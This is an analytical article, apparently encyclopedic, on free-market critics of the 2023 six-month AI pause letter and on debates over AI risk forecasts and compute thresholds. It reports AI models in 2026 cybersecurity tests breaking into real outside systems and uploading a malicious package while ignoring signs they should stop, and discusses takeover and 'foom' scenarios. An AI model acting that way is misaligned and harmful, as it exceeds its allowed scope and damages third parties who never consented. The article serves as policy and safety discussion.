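# Libertarian and pro-progress responses to the March 2023 open letter for a six-month AI pause

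## The letter and the people who answered it

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every artificial intelligence laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute (FLI) is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. More than 30,000 people have signed it. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), but by July 2026 Fortune (2026) was reporting that people inside the laboratories wanted a government-backed way to slow down.

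Libertarian economists, writers at free-market think tanks and technology investors were among the letter's earliest and strongest opponents. Libertarians, broadly, want government to leave people and markets alone unless it has a strong reason to interfere. Not all of these opponents would call themselves libertarians, and much of their case rested on claims that anyone can evaluate, such as those about how well people foresee a technology's dangers and what China would do while American companies paused.

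### What the letter asked for

A company makes a model in a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, and then runs the finished model for its customers. FLI asked for a halt only to training runs that would produce something more powerful than GPT-4. These would have been the next frontier models, the field's term for models at or beyond the most capable level of their day.

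The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. On the first day of coverage, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that FLI had not defined the "power" of a model or explained how anyone would verify that a laboratory had stopped.

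During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write a shared set of safety protocols, with outside experts to audit and oversee them. A system that met the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law. FLI also wanted developers to work with policymakers on a longer programme:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
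- watermarks and other marks of origin, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- a system of auditing and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that FLI expected, especially to democracy.

One sentence in the letter drew more criticism than any item on this list. FLI wrote that laboratories should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that the required confidence should rise with the size of a system's possible effects. Read strictly, this is a rule for all future models, with no six-month limit. FLI supported it by citing a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. "That point is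 now", FLI replied. In a footnote, FLI listed precedents for stopping: human cloning, the modification of inheritable human genes, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible) and eugenics.

FLI said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Companies could keep selling existing products and working on smaller models, and FLI urged laboratories to spend the time making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi), welcomed the letter with reservations and added that companies could still collect data, refine finished models and connect them to other software. Mowshowitz estimated that at most four organisations could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the following six months. FLI also did not ask anyone to stop making chips, which led to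 worry about a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates unused during a halt and allows a sudden jump when training resumes.

Some opponents attacked a much broader halt than the letter proposed. *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, described the letter as a call to "freeze deployment and research". The letter did not call for a freeze on deployment, and its proposed pause would have left nearly all research unaffected.

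### Dates, names and numbers

The letter appeared in the news a week after the date written on it. FLI had circulated the text under embargo, and someone shared it on social media too early. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* puts publication on Tuesday 28 March, while the New York Times reported a Wednesday release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed on the Wednesday, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a statement from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded.

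The letter leaked before FLI had set up proper checks, and pranksters signed it as OpenAI head Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. FLI removed the false names and stopped displaying new ones until it had verified them.

The published signature totals do not fit together. Kahn counted more than 1,100 on the morning of 29 March. On Friday 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported more than 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, wrote of over 30,000. FLI's own copy of the letter from 5 May shows 27,565. The newsletter figure most likely included every name submitted, and the others only the names FLI had processed; Mowshowitz mentioned a backlog at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* now gives a total of 31,810.

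FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, who holds the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Bengio and Russell headed the list, and the best-known business signatories were Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) described FLI as funded and advised by Musk, and Vice reported that he gave it $10 million in 2015.

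Signatories further down the list included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the physicist John Hopfield, whose work on neural networks helped found the field, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, so economists were divided over the letter. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed it, but nobody from OpenAI did.

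Some signatories had reservations about the letter. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, told Reuters that the letter was imperfect but right in spirit. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image-generating software, signed and then wrote on Twitter that a six-month pause was not the best idea.

### FLI's first reply, and a more drastic demand

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered its critics within days. Its first official reply, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), is dated 31 March. According to a disclaimer at the top, it represents only FLI's views. The signatories may hold other views.

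The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) most useful answer concerns the letter's missing definition of power. FLI proposed to measure it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run, and suggested that a pause could cover all runs above some threshold, but gave no figure. Anyone who wanted to set the threshold at GPT-4's level would have lacked the figure too, because OpenAI had not published the details of how it built the model. In the same document, FLI conceded that the governance measures on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also offered a closer precedent than cloning, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. On 12 April FLI published a paper of detailed recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

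By then the letter had become mixed up with a second text, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Time magazine published on 29 March. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had warned for two decades that a machine more intelligent than people would probably kill them. This is the extreme form of existential risk, which covers both human extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He thought the letter was a step in the right direction but refused to sign it because six months was far too short. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs.

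FLI had not asked for a permanent ban enforced by airstrikes, but several critics responded to its letter and Yudkowsky's article together. The AEI essay moves from the letter to the airstrikes in its second sentence. Adam Thierer, one of its three authors, did the same a day later in Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023), and wrote that Yudkowsky might even be open to using nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky had written about running a risk of nuclear war, which is alarming but different from using nuclear weapons. As a result, replies to the proposal for a voluntary six-month pause include arguments against a permanent, armed ban, and some of those arguments are much weaker when applied to the pause.

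### Who the critics were

Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, sorted the letter's critics into five camps the day after the story broke. Two had little in common with libertarians. The linguist Emily Bender accused FLI of feeding exaggerated claims about AI, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan complained that a pause would do nothing about harms AI was already causing. The other camps held that the money at stake made a halt impractical, that China would gain, and that a government ban would set a dangerous precedent. The free-market critics drew on all of these arguments.

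Tyler Cowen was the most active of them; Mowshowitz called him the "de facto opposition leader". Cowen is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, where he directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre (The Book Haven, *Tyler Cowen*). His main essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), came out two days before the letter made the news. In it he argues against confident predictions of doom and names Yudkowsky as an example. The essay was reprinted in May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). His direct reply to FLI, *The permanent pause?* (2023), is a short post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded, and deals mostly with the quality of government. His newspaper column *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (Cowen, 2023) appeared on 3 April.

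Cowen calls himself a libertarian, with a reservation. In his column *Libertarianism isn't dead. It's just reinventing itself* (2021), he used the phrase 'a lifelong "libertarian" (quotes very much necessary)'. He set out his creed, State Capacity Libertarianism, in Marginal Revolution's *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020). *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"* (Hammond, 2020) summed it up as the view that capitalism works better alongside a strong and high-quality government. Cowen listed good laws for new technology and "keeping China at bay" among the tasks of such a government. He therefore had no objection in principle to a capable state, and his quarrel with FLI was over what the existing American government could do well.

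The Libertarianism.org profile *Robin Hanson* lists Hanson, a colleague at George Mason, as a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for the study of existential risk. In *Libertarian Varieties*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the university's economists "tend to lean libertarian", but that he only leans against government intervention and often finds reason to accept it. He is wary of intervention because it tends to produce arrangements that adapt and innovate slowly.

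Ronald Bailey is the science correspondent of Reason, a libertarian magazine with the motto "Free Minds and Free Markets". His reply of 30 March, *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (Bailey, 2023), is the plainest libertarian answer to the letter. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, has similar politics and wrote for a blog "dedicated to keeping politicians' hands off the 'net". He wrote the AEI essay with Brent Orrell of AEI and Chris Messerole of the Brookings Institution, which is not libertarian. The three had met on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce.

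James Pethokoukis, also of AEI, instead called his case "pro-progress" in *No to the AI Pause* (2023), an issue of his Faster, Please! newsletter. Pro-progress writers hold that faster technological and economic growth is a leading moral and political goal, and they can also favour generous public spending on science. The same issue carries an interview with Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who urged policymakers to ignore the letter and speed up the deployment of AI. Castro also wanted investment in data as essential infrastructure, so he was not asking government to stand aside.

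The investors and executives argued less from doctrine. Bill Ackman, a hedge-fund manager, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause chiefly because rivals abroad would use the time. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large stakes in technology companies, argued against fears of AI more broadly, from extinction to lost jobs, in *AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June (Andreessen, 2023).

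People with libertarian sympathies took different sides. Musk signed the letter, and in 2021 Cowen had named him among the most influential current figures in libertarianism, while doubting that he was formally a libertarian. Mowshowitz thought it notable that some very libertarian-leaning people were now openly calling for regulation and audits.

### Ideas the critics shared

Most of these critics believed that people learn what a technology does by using it, making mistakes and correcting them. Cowen invoked Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that knowledge grows by discovering errors. Bailey argued that human beings advance "through trial and error" and are very bad at foresight.

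The critics therefore distrusted requirements for prior permission. If nobody can know an invention's effects in advance, requiring proof that it is safe will stop good inventions along with bad ones. The critics called this requirement the precautionary principle. They preferred to let developers proceed and to deal with harm through courts, consumer protection and specific rules as problems arose. They saw FLI's sentence about being confident of positive effects as a pure form of the precautionary principle. Even Mowshowitz, who was on the other side, called the burden of proof his biggest worry about the letter and thought it was close to a de facto ban.

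A fear of slow growth lay behind both. Two days before the news broke, Pethokoukis wrote that AI might end a half-century slump in American productivity, or output per hour of work. To someone who sees that slump as decades of lost wealth and health, delay also harms people, even though nobody can identify them.

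## Whether anyone could foresee the danger

FLI asked laboratories to pause because of what future systems might do. Several critics replied that nobody can know what they will do, so fears about them are a poor reason to stop. Cowen made this case at greatest length in his essay of 27 March 2023, which argued against predictions of catastrophe rather than against a six-month pause.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

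Cowen wrote that nearly all living Americans have spent their whole lives with the safety of American dominance over much of the world and without truly radical technological change. He called this a bubble "outside of history" and thought AI was about to burst it.

Cowen's main example was the printing press. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he linked it to Europe's wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea what was coming. Cowen wrote that anyone replaying history would still take the press "in a heartbeat". He thought the same of fire, though its first users had good reason to fear that everything would burn.

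His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody is good at predicting the medium-term or long-term effects of a radical technology. People can predict the short term, but imperfectly.
2. Every specific account of where AI will lead is therefore unlikely, and human extinction is one of those accounts.
3. Society cannot choose to stand still, because the stable period is ending anyway.
4. AI offers immense benefits, including help against other existential risks.
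5. So society should "take the plunge".

Cowen called the attitude behind the first two premises "radical agnosticism". A radical agnostic refuses to argue on the terms of someone who forecasts doom, and so doesn't offer a forecast of safety in reply. Cowen was especially wary of long arguments. He thought people who reason at length from a blank slate become steadily more pessimistic, because destruction is easy to picture while a future that works requires many things to fit together, and that they mistake their pessimism for knowledge. He mocked nine-part arguments built on concepts from LessWrong, the online forum where Yudkowsky and his readers had discussed AI for years. But he supported practical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

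Cowen anticipated the objection that no one would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answered with the third premise, that people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do about AI. He said they should therefore ask whether they will at least "get something" for their trouble. He added that the United States was ahead and should not wait for a Chinese version of the technology.

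Cowen's agnosticism also cannot support his forecast that the good from the end of technological stasis would "considerably outweigh the bad", because that is a long-run prediction about a radical technology. An argument that most major inventions have done more good than harm would support the forecast only if AI is like those inventions, which the people he was criticising denied.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

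Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a large following among people who worry about AI, replied within three days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* summarizes Cowen's reasoning as the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander had seen people reason the same way about when powerful AI would arrive. They had no idea when it would come, so they concluded that it was far off, but since 2017 progress had been faster than most of them expected.

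Alexander wrote that he would normally look for the best version of an opponent's case, but he could not work out what it was. He answered three possible versions instead.

One argument relied on base rates, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Nothing has ever wiped out humanity, so the estimated risk of extinction should stay very low without strong evidence. Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would know nothing about it, and no starship has ever killed humanity, but they would have no reason to relax, because no starship has ever come before.

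It is hard to decide which past cases are comparable to AI. Counting a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, gives an extinction rate of about zero. The rate is about 100 percent if the cases are instead the dozen or so times, from australopithecus onwards, that a more intelligent species succeeded its ancestor, because Alexander says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time. LessWrong's users call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". The second count is crude, since an ancestral species can also vanish by evolving into its successor, but Alexander needed only to show that the low estimate depended on a choice Cowen had not defended. Cowen's examples, the printing press and fire, are both inventions and cannot make plans, whereas people who fear AI mostly fear systems that can.

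Alexander's next version of the argument was that if AI could turn out in a hundred ways and extinction is only one of them, the chance of extinction is one percent. He returned to the starship, whose aliens might want to study humanity, share their technology, convert people to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus, or might be long dead. Someone could extend this list until the calculated chance of being killed fell below half a percent, without learning anything about the ship. This version is close to Cowen's own words, since he wrote that "all the possibilities are distant" and put extinction on a par with the others. It fails because many different stories end in extinction, and their combined probability can be substantial even if each is improbable.

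The last version was a rule that an unproven danger counts as zero. Alexander compared it to the reasoning of doctors in the first weeks of the coronavirus, who found no studies on whether the virus could pass between people, announced that there was no evidence that it could, and so opposed precautions. Two weeks before his essay, Cowen (2023) had drawn a different lesson from the pandemic in *Second-guess AI 'experts'*. He complained that America had kept its schools closed for far too long, and noted that public-health officials learn to put safety above everything else. The pandemic offers examples of both too little caution and too much, so it gives neither man much help in deciding which error FLI was making.

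Alexander also wanted Cowen to state a probability that AI will cause human extinction. Alexander's own estimate was 33 percent, and he cited a survey that, by his reading, put the median AI researcher's estimate at 5 to 10 percent. Cowen's "distant possibility" could have meant any of these figures, or one percent, or nothing definite. Alexander argued that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, using the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" as his example. In his view, anyone who gives a different figure must have a further reason and should state it.

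This rule has the same fault that Alexander found in counting scenarios. It gives extinction a 50 percent chance if the options are extinction and survival, but 33 percent if they are extinction, decline and prosperity. Because the answer depends on how the future is divided up, ignorance alone does not support a high number any more than a low one. Alexander's 33 percent must therefore rest on arguments about AI itself, which he did not give in this post. His central criticism of Cowen, that not knowing what AI will do is no reason to think it safe, does not need the figure.

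### Whether the calm was ending anyway

Alexander quoted Cowen's remarks on the difficulty of prediction and his call to take the plunge, but left out the paragraphs in between, where Cowen argued that the stable period was over in any case. Alexander came closest to answering that argument in a joke at the end, where he wrote that American society was designed "for excellence at strangling innovation" and had finally met a problem that only obstructionists and overactive regulators could solve. If he was even half serious, he was denying Cowen's claim that "We already have taken the plunge".

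Cowen replied to Alexander almost at once. Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), a blog post of 30 March, links to the reply and lists Mowshowitz among Cowen's critics. Alexander then answered Cowen, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* he told his readers that the two were partly arguing about whether he had misunderstood the original essay. Some evidence suggests he had. Cowen never wrote that everything would be fine, and he expected "the absolute quantity of the bad disruptions" to be high. He argued that holding back would not spare anyone the uncertainty, and if that is true, his argument is not a fallacy.

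The economics blogger Noah Smith (2023) liked Cowen's essay but rejected its account of the recent past as a long calm. He thought the world had been living with truly radical technological change for more than a decade. If so, Americans already had some practice with upheaval, and Cowen's choice between stasis and an unknown future was too stark.

Even if Cowen was right about the calm, his conclusion does not follow for a short pause. A society that cannot avoid change can still slow it down and has reason to check that it is safe, and FLI had asked for only six months without one kind of training run. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, replied to Cowen on 6 April in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (Aschenbrenner, 2023). He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental work, to be in effect the most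 powerful weapon ever created, and he thought neither "lockdown forever" nor "let 'er rip" was a productive response to it.

Cowen's third premise therefore works much better against Yudkowsky's indefinite shutdown than against the letter. To use it against a six-month pause, Cowen would have had to show that laboratories could do nothing useful in that time or that rivals would take advantage of the pause.

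### A demand for a model

In April Cowen tried to shift the burden of proof to those who feared AGI. In a post on Marginal Revolution (2023), he asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is fairly high. He had asked GPT-4 and "people who ought to know" and had found nothing that met his standard. He remarked that Alexander and Mowshowitz cite many sources on almost every other subject but had never pointed to such a paper. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99, 80 or even 30 percent, someone ought to be able to model how it would happen. He conceded that the absence of a paper did not prove the worriers wrong, but asked young readers what they would infer from it in any other field.

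Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, replied in the comments, and Cowen gave the reply its own post. Ngo agreed that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to write formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. He doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish as a credible scientific hypothesis that AGI might seek power in ways its makers did not intend. He thought most people who found this credible would want researchers to make it a priority, whether they put the chance at 10 or 90 percent.

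In May, Cowen repeated this complaint on EconTalk, an economics podcast hosted by Russ Roberts. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, his post about the episode, includes its description. According to that description, he argued that the worriers "need to make a more convincing case" and were too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. On the podcast, he compared AI with COVID and climate change, where anyone can check the models against data.

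His demand was a reasonable challenge to people who were nearly certain of doom, as Yudkowsky was. It had less force against FLI, whose letter gave no probability. It is also hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism. Epidemiologists can fit their models to past epidemics, but nobody has data on a past AGI, so a model of its effects would consist mostly of assumptions. Someone who believes that "No one can foresee those futures" would have little reason to trust the result. A model might still have made the worriers' assumptions easier to find and criticise than they were in arguments scattered over a decade of forum posts.

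### Bailey's list of failed prophecies

Bailey relied on the historical record. FLI's demand for confidence in good effects amounted, as Bailey read it, to "nearly perfect foresight", which is more than the letter's wording requires. He answered with a list of forecasts that had failed, and expanded it for the July issue of Reason. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, gave these examples:

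| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Russell, philosopher | 1963 | Odds of three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear weapons |
| Paul Ehrlich, biologist | 1968 | Hundreds of millions of deaths from famine in the 1970s |
| S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution | 1970 | Extinction of 75 percent of animal species before 2000 |
| Colin Campbell, petroleum geologist | 2002 | A peak in oil production, then war, starvation and possibly human extinction |

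The entry on oil is questionable. In March Bailey wrote that production failed to peak in 2006, but in July he gave Campbell's date as around 2022, which was too recent for anyone to have declared the forecast a failure.

Lists like this also have a selection problem. A forecast of human extinction that came true would leave nobody to record it, so every such forecast that people can look back on is false. Suppose humanity faced ten dangers in turn, each with a one in ten chance of destroying it. It would survive all ten about 35 percent of the time, and the survivors would remember ten false alarms. People in a world where all ten dangers were imaginary would have the same record, though their survival had not depended on luck.

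Some philosophers think survival should still count as ordinary evidence. Even on that view, Russell's forecast is not a clear failure, because odds of three to one against survival leave a one in four chance of it. Someone who thought nuclear weapons almost harmless would have expected survival with near certainty, so the outcome favours that view over Russell's by a factor of about four. This is some evidence, but it comes from a single case. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis are better evidence of how dangerous the period was, because they leave witnesses.

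Ehrlich's famine and Ripley's extinctions do not have this problem, since people would have been alive to see them. But Bailey chose them because they had not happened. To judge how far to discount a new warning, a reader would need to know how many old ones came true, including the repeated warnings of a pandemic before 2020. In his first article, Bailey also listed failed predictions that were not apocalyptic, such as moon colonies in the 1970s and ten million driverless cars, which were not on the roads in 2023. Those predictions overestimated progress, whereas Alexander pointed out that most people had recently underestimated progress in AI.

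A passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten contains a version of Bailey's argument that uses only AI examples: people worried about models trained with 10^23 operations, then about models trained with ten times as many, and both turned out to be safe. But if danger begins at some unknown size, every model below that size will be safe, and the record will look just as reassuring right before the first dangerous model. A safe model is good evidence about models of the same size, but weaker evidence about one ten times larger.

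Bailey wanted to rely on trial and error, and he praised OpenAI for releasing less powerful versions first so that it would not have only "one shot to get it right". Trial and error is a good way to deal with poor foresight as long as the early mistakes are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. Yudkowsky and Bailey disagreed about whether early mistakes with AI would meet those conditions.

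### Hanson's argument for waiting

Hanson was willing to make long-range forecasts, and in a post on Overcoming Bias from before the letter, he extrapolated from the history of economic growth. The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years. If past trends continue, he wrote, it will enter a transition at some point in "the next few centuries", and about a decade later it may be doubling every few months. He thought AI was the most likely cause, perhaps in the form of software copies of human brains.

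Hanson argued that people learn to control things by working with them. In 1500, people could do little to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons, and he believed people in 2023 knew about as little about the AI-run businesses of the future. Instead of spending on safety research, he thought, they would do better to save their resources or improve their control of the organisations they already had. He already held this view in September 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that people would know more about the problem later, and that anyone who wanted to spend heavily on it sooner needed a compelling reason.

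Hanson applied the argument to the letter in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 14 April 2023). He wrote that existing AIs were not powerful enough to cause harm and that hardly anyone knew how future ones would be built or used. He expected their makers to keep them under control, since companies test and monitor AI closely, both because testing is cheap and because a bad system exposes them to embarrassment and liability for damage. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the company, he was willing to extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

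This approach would fail in a very sudden disaster, since nobody would have time to learn from it. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued for years about one such case, which they called "foom", in which a single AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. In extracts from the essay that Arjun Panickssery (2023) posted online, Hanson put the probability at "much less than one percent". He reasoned that it would require too many unlikely things at once. The system must discover a much faster way of improving itself that works for a very wide range of tasks, and its makers must keep the discovery from their rivals. The system must also turn from a tool into an agent with its own goals, those goals must change radically, and the owners must fail to notice.

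Alexander had asked Cowen for this kind of estimate, with a number and reasons behind it. If six independent conditions each have a 40 percent chance, all six will hold only about 0.4 percent of the time. But the conditions may not be independent. Vasco Grilo, a reader, commented that a system able to improve itself would probably also progress quickly, so two of Hanson's rare events tend to occur together.

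A disaster may not need all the conditions either. In the same discussion, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller imagined a government that orders an AI agent, during a crisis, to reduce an enemy's ability to do damage. The agent has no goals of its own and has never improved itself, but it is very good at breaking into computers and follows its instructions literally, not as intended. Within hours it has paralysed a country and millions are dead. Miller thought such cases much more likely than foom over the next decade or so.

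Hanson's comparison with the year 1500 depends on his timetable. If AI will not transform the economy for a century or more, early work on control is probably wasted. But FLI was worried about the next few models, which laboratories expected to build with methods much like those behind GPT-4. Hanson wanted people to learn from "concrete fielded systems", and GPT-4 was one, so spending six months studying it would have suited his principle. Separately, he opposed a slowdown because he feared that regulation would stop progress altogether, as he believed it had with nuclear power.

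Hanson also pointed to past scares about automation, which he said had recurred about every thirty years since the 1930s and had been wrong each time. This record is more informative than a list of failed extinction predictions, because people would have survived mass unemployment and could have recorded it. Bailey ended his July article by quoting Hanson's advice that "now is not the time to regulate A.I."

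### The forecasts in 2026

In 2023 Hanson called the best AIs "still quite weak" and a long way from having a big economic effect. AI has since improved very quickly. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

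Hanson's forecast was about economic growth, which has not taken off in the same way. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, said on a Cato Institute podcast in 2026 that AI had not yet had a big effect on productivity and employment statistics. Hanson's "the next few centuries" may still prove right, but the year 1500 is now a poor comparison because people who want to control powerful AI now have powerful AI to study.

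Hanson's statement that AI could not cause harm is also out of date. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

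Miller had outlined this type of failure three years earlier: a capable agent pursues its assigned task and ignores signs that it should stop. Nothing on the scale of his story followed, but Cowen's claim that nobody can foresee such things was too sweeping, at least over three years. Hanson and Bailey can also find support here, because Anthropic learned about the problem by running real systems and published what it found. But the tests caused the break-ins, and the owners of the outside systems had not agreed to take part. Hanson's proposal to extend liability to cover harms to outsiders was meant for such cases.

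The catastrophe that Yudkowsky feared has not happened, although laboratories have gone far beyond GPT-4. This counts against anyone who expected the next generation of models to be lethal. It counts much less against Alexander, who gave no date for his 33 percent risk and thought humanity would more likely be fine. The six months that FLI had wanted for its pause ended in September 2023 without a disaster, as the critics expected. But FLI had wanted the time for writing safety rules, and the lack of a disaster in those months does not show whether the rules would have prevented later accidents.

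In an interview quoted by The Book Haven, Cowen said, "I've never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reported in May that Cowen saw the main difficulty as adjusting to a new reality, not mass unemployment. He had similarly warned in 2023 that hardly anyone was ready to live through real historical change.

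In July 2026, though, he signed a more urgent statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) described it as a warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 had signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, told Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog" and that it was extraordinarily difficult to predict what would happen next.

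The signatories, who included Cowen, wanted economists and policymakers to study the effects of AI and to build "incentives, guardrails and institutions" to steer it. Signing did not require them to expect extinction or support a pause, and Cowen had already favoured alignment work in 2023. But Korinek treated uncertainty as a reason to prepare, whereas Cowen had used it in his essay mainly to discount the worst forecasts. Cochrane objected to the statement on much the same grounds as the critics of 2023, who had included Cowen. He cited earlier alarms about overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear power and the climate, and argued that society should deal with AI's problems if and when they occur.

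## Whether a pause could be carried out

Many critics who opposed a pause also thought it could not be carried out. They gave four reasons, often together: nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", nobody could check whether a laboratory had stopped, rivals would not agree, and six months was too short to matter. Each objection needs its own answer. A critic who thinks six months is too short to matter will also find it hard to argue that a pause would do great damage.

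Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who then worked at Google, raised two objections in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023). He called FLI's criterion "too vague to be practical" and warned of "a serious coordination problem", in which companies or nations that paused might fall far behind those that refused. He declined to sign because he thought there was "a more tailored way" to address the signatories' safety concerns.

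### Defining the limit

The letter based its limit on a model's capabilities, which is awkward for a ban on training because a laboratory learns how capable a model is only by training it. The Future of Life Institute later proposed basing the limit on training compute. This avoids the problem, since a company has to reserve chips and time before a run and so knows roughly how many operations the run will take. The institute added that most researchers considered compute a good proxy for a model's power.

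Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations. A government could have used that estimate, or a round number near it, as a threshold, so Kurzweil's complaint was a fair criticism of the open letter but not of the idea behind it. Policymakers have since worked with such figures. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point for regulation when it backed SB 53, a Californian AI bill.

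The letter also did not say whether the pause covered further work on existing models. Under a literal reading, refining GPT-4 until it outperformed its March 2023 version would count as training a more powerful system. Mowshowitz read the letter more narrowly, writing on TheZvi that he expected the pause to stop OpenAI's training of GPT-5, if that had begun, and perhaps similar runs at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI could move the idle chips to further work on GPT-4.

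Later results suggest that a pause under the narrow reading would have allowed considerable progress to continue. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

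### Why a fixed threshold leaks

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations, so a threshold that never moves permits stronger and stronger models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability and fitted a simple relation:

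capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. A rise in b divides the compute a developer needs for the same capability by exp(rise in b ÷ k). With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year among leading models, the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year.

Sixfold in a year means √6, or about 2.4, in six months. Suppose a government had barred all runs above 2 × 10^25 operations in March 2023 and had then left the limit alone:

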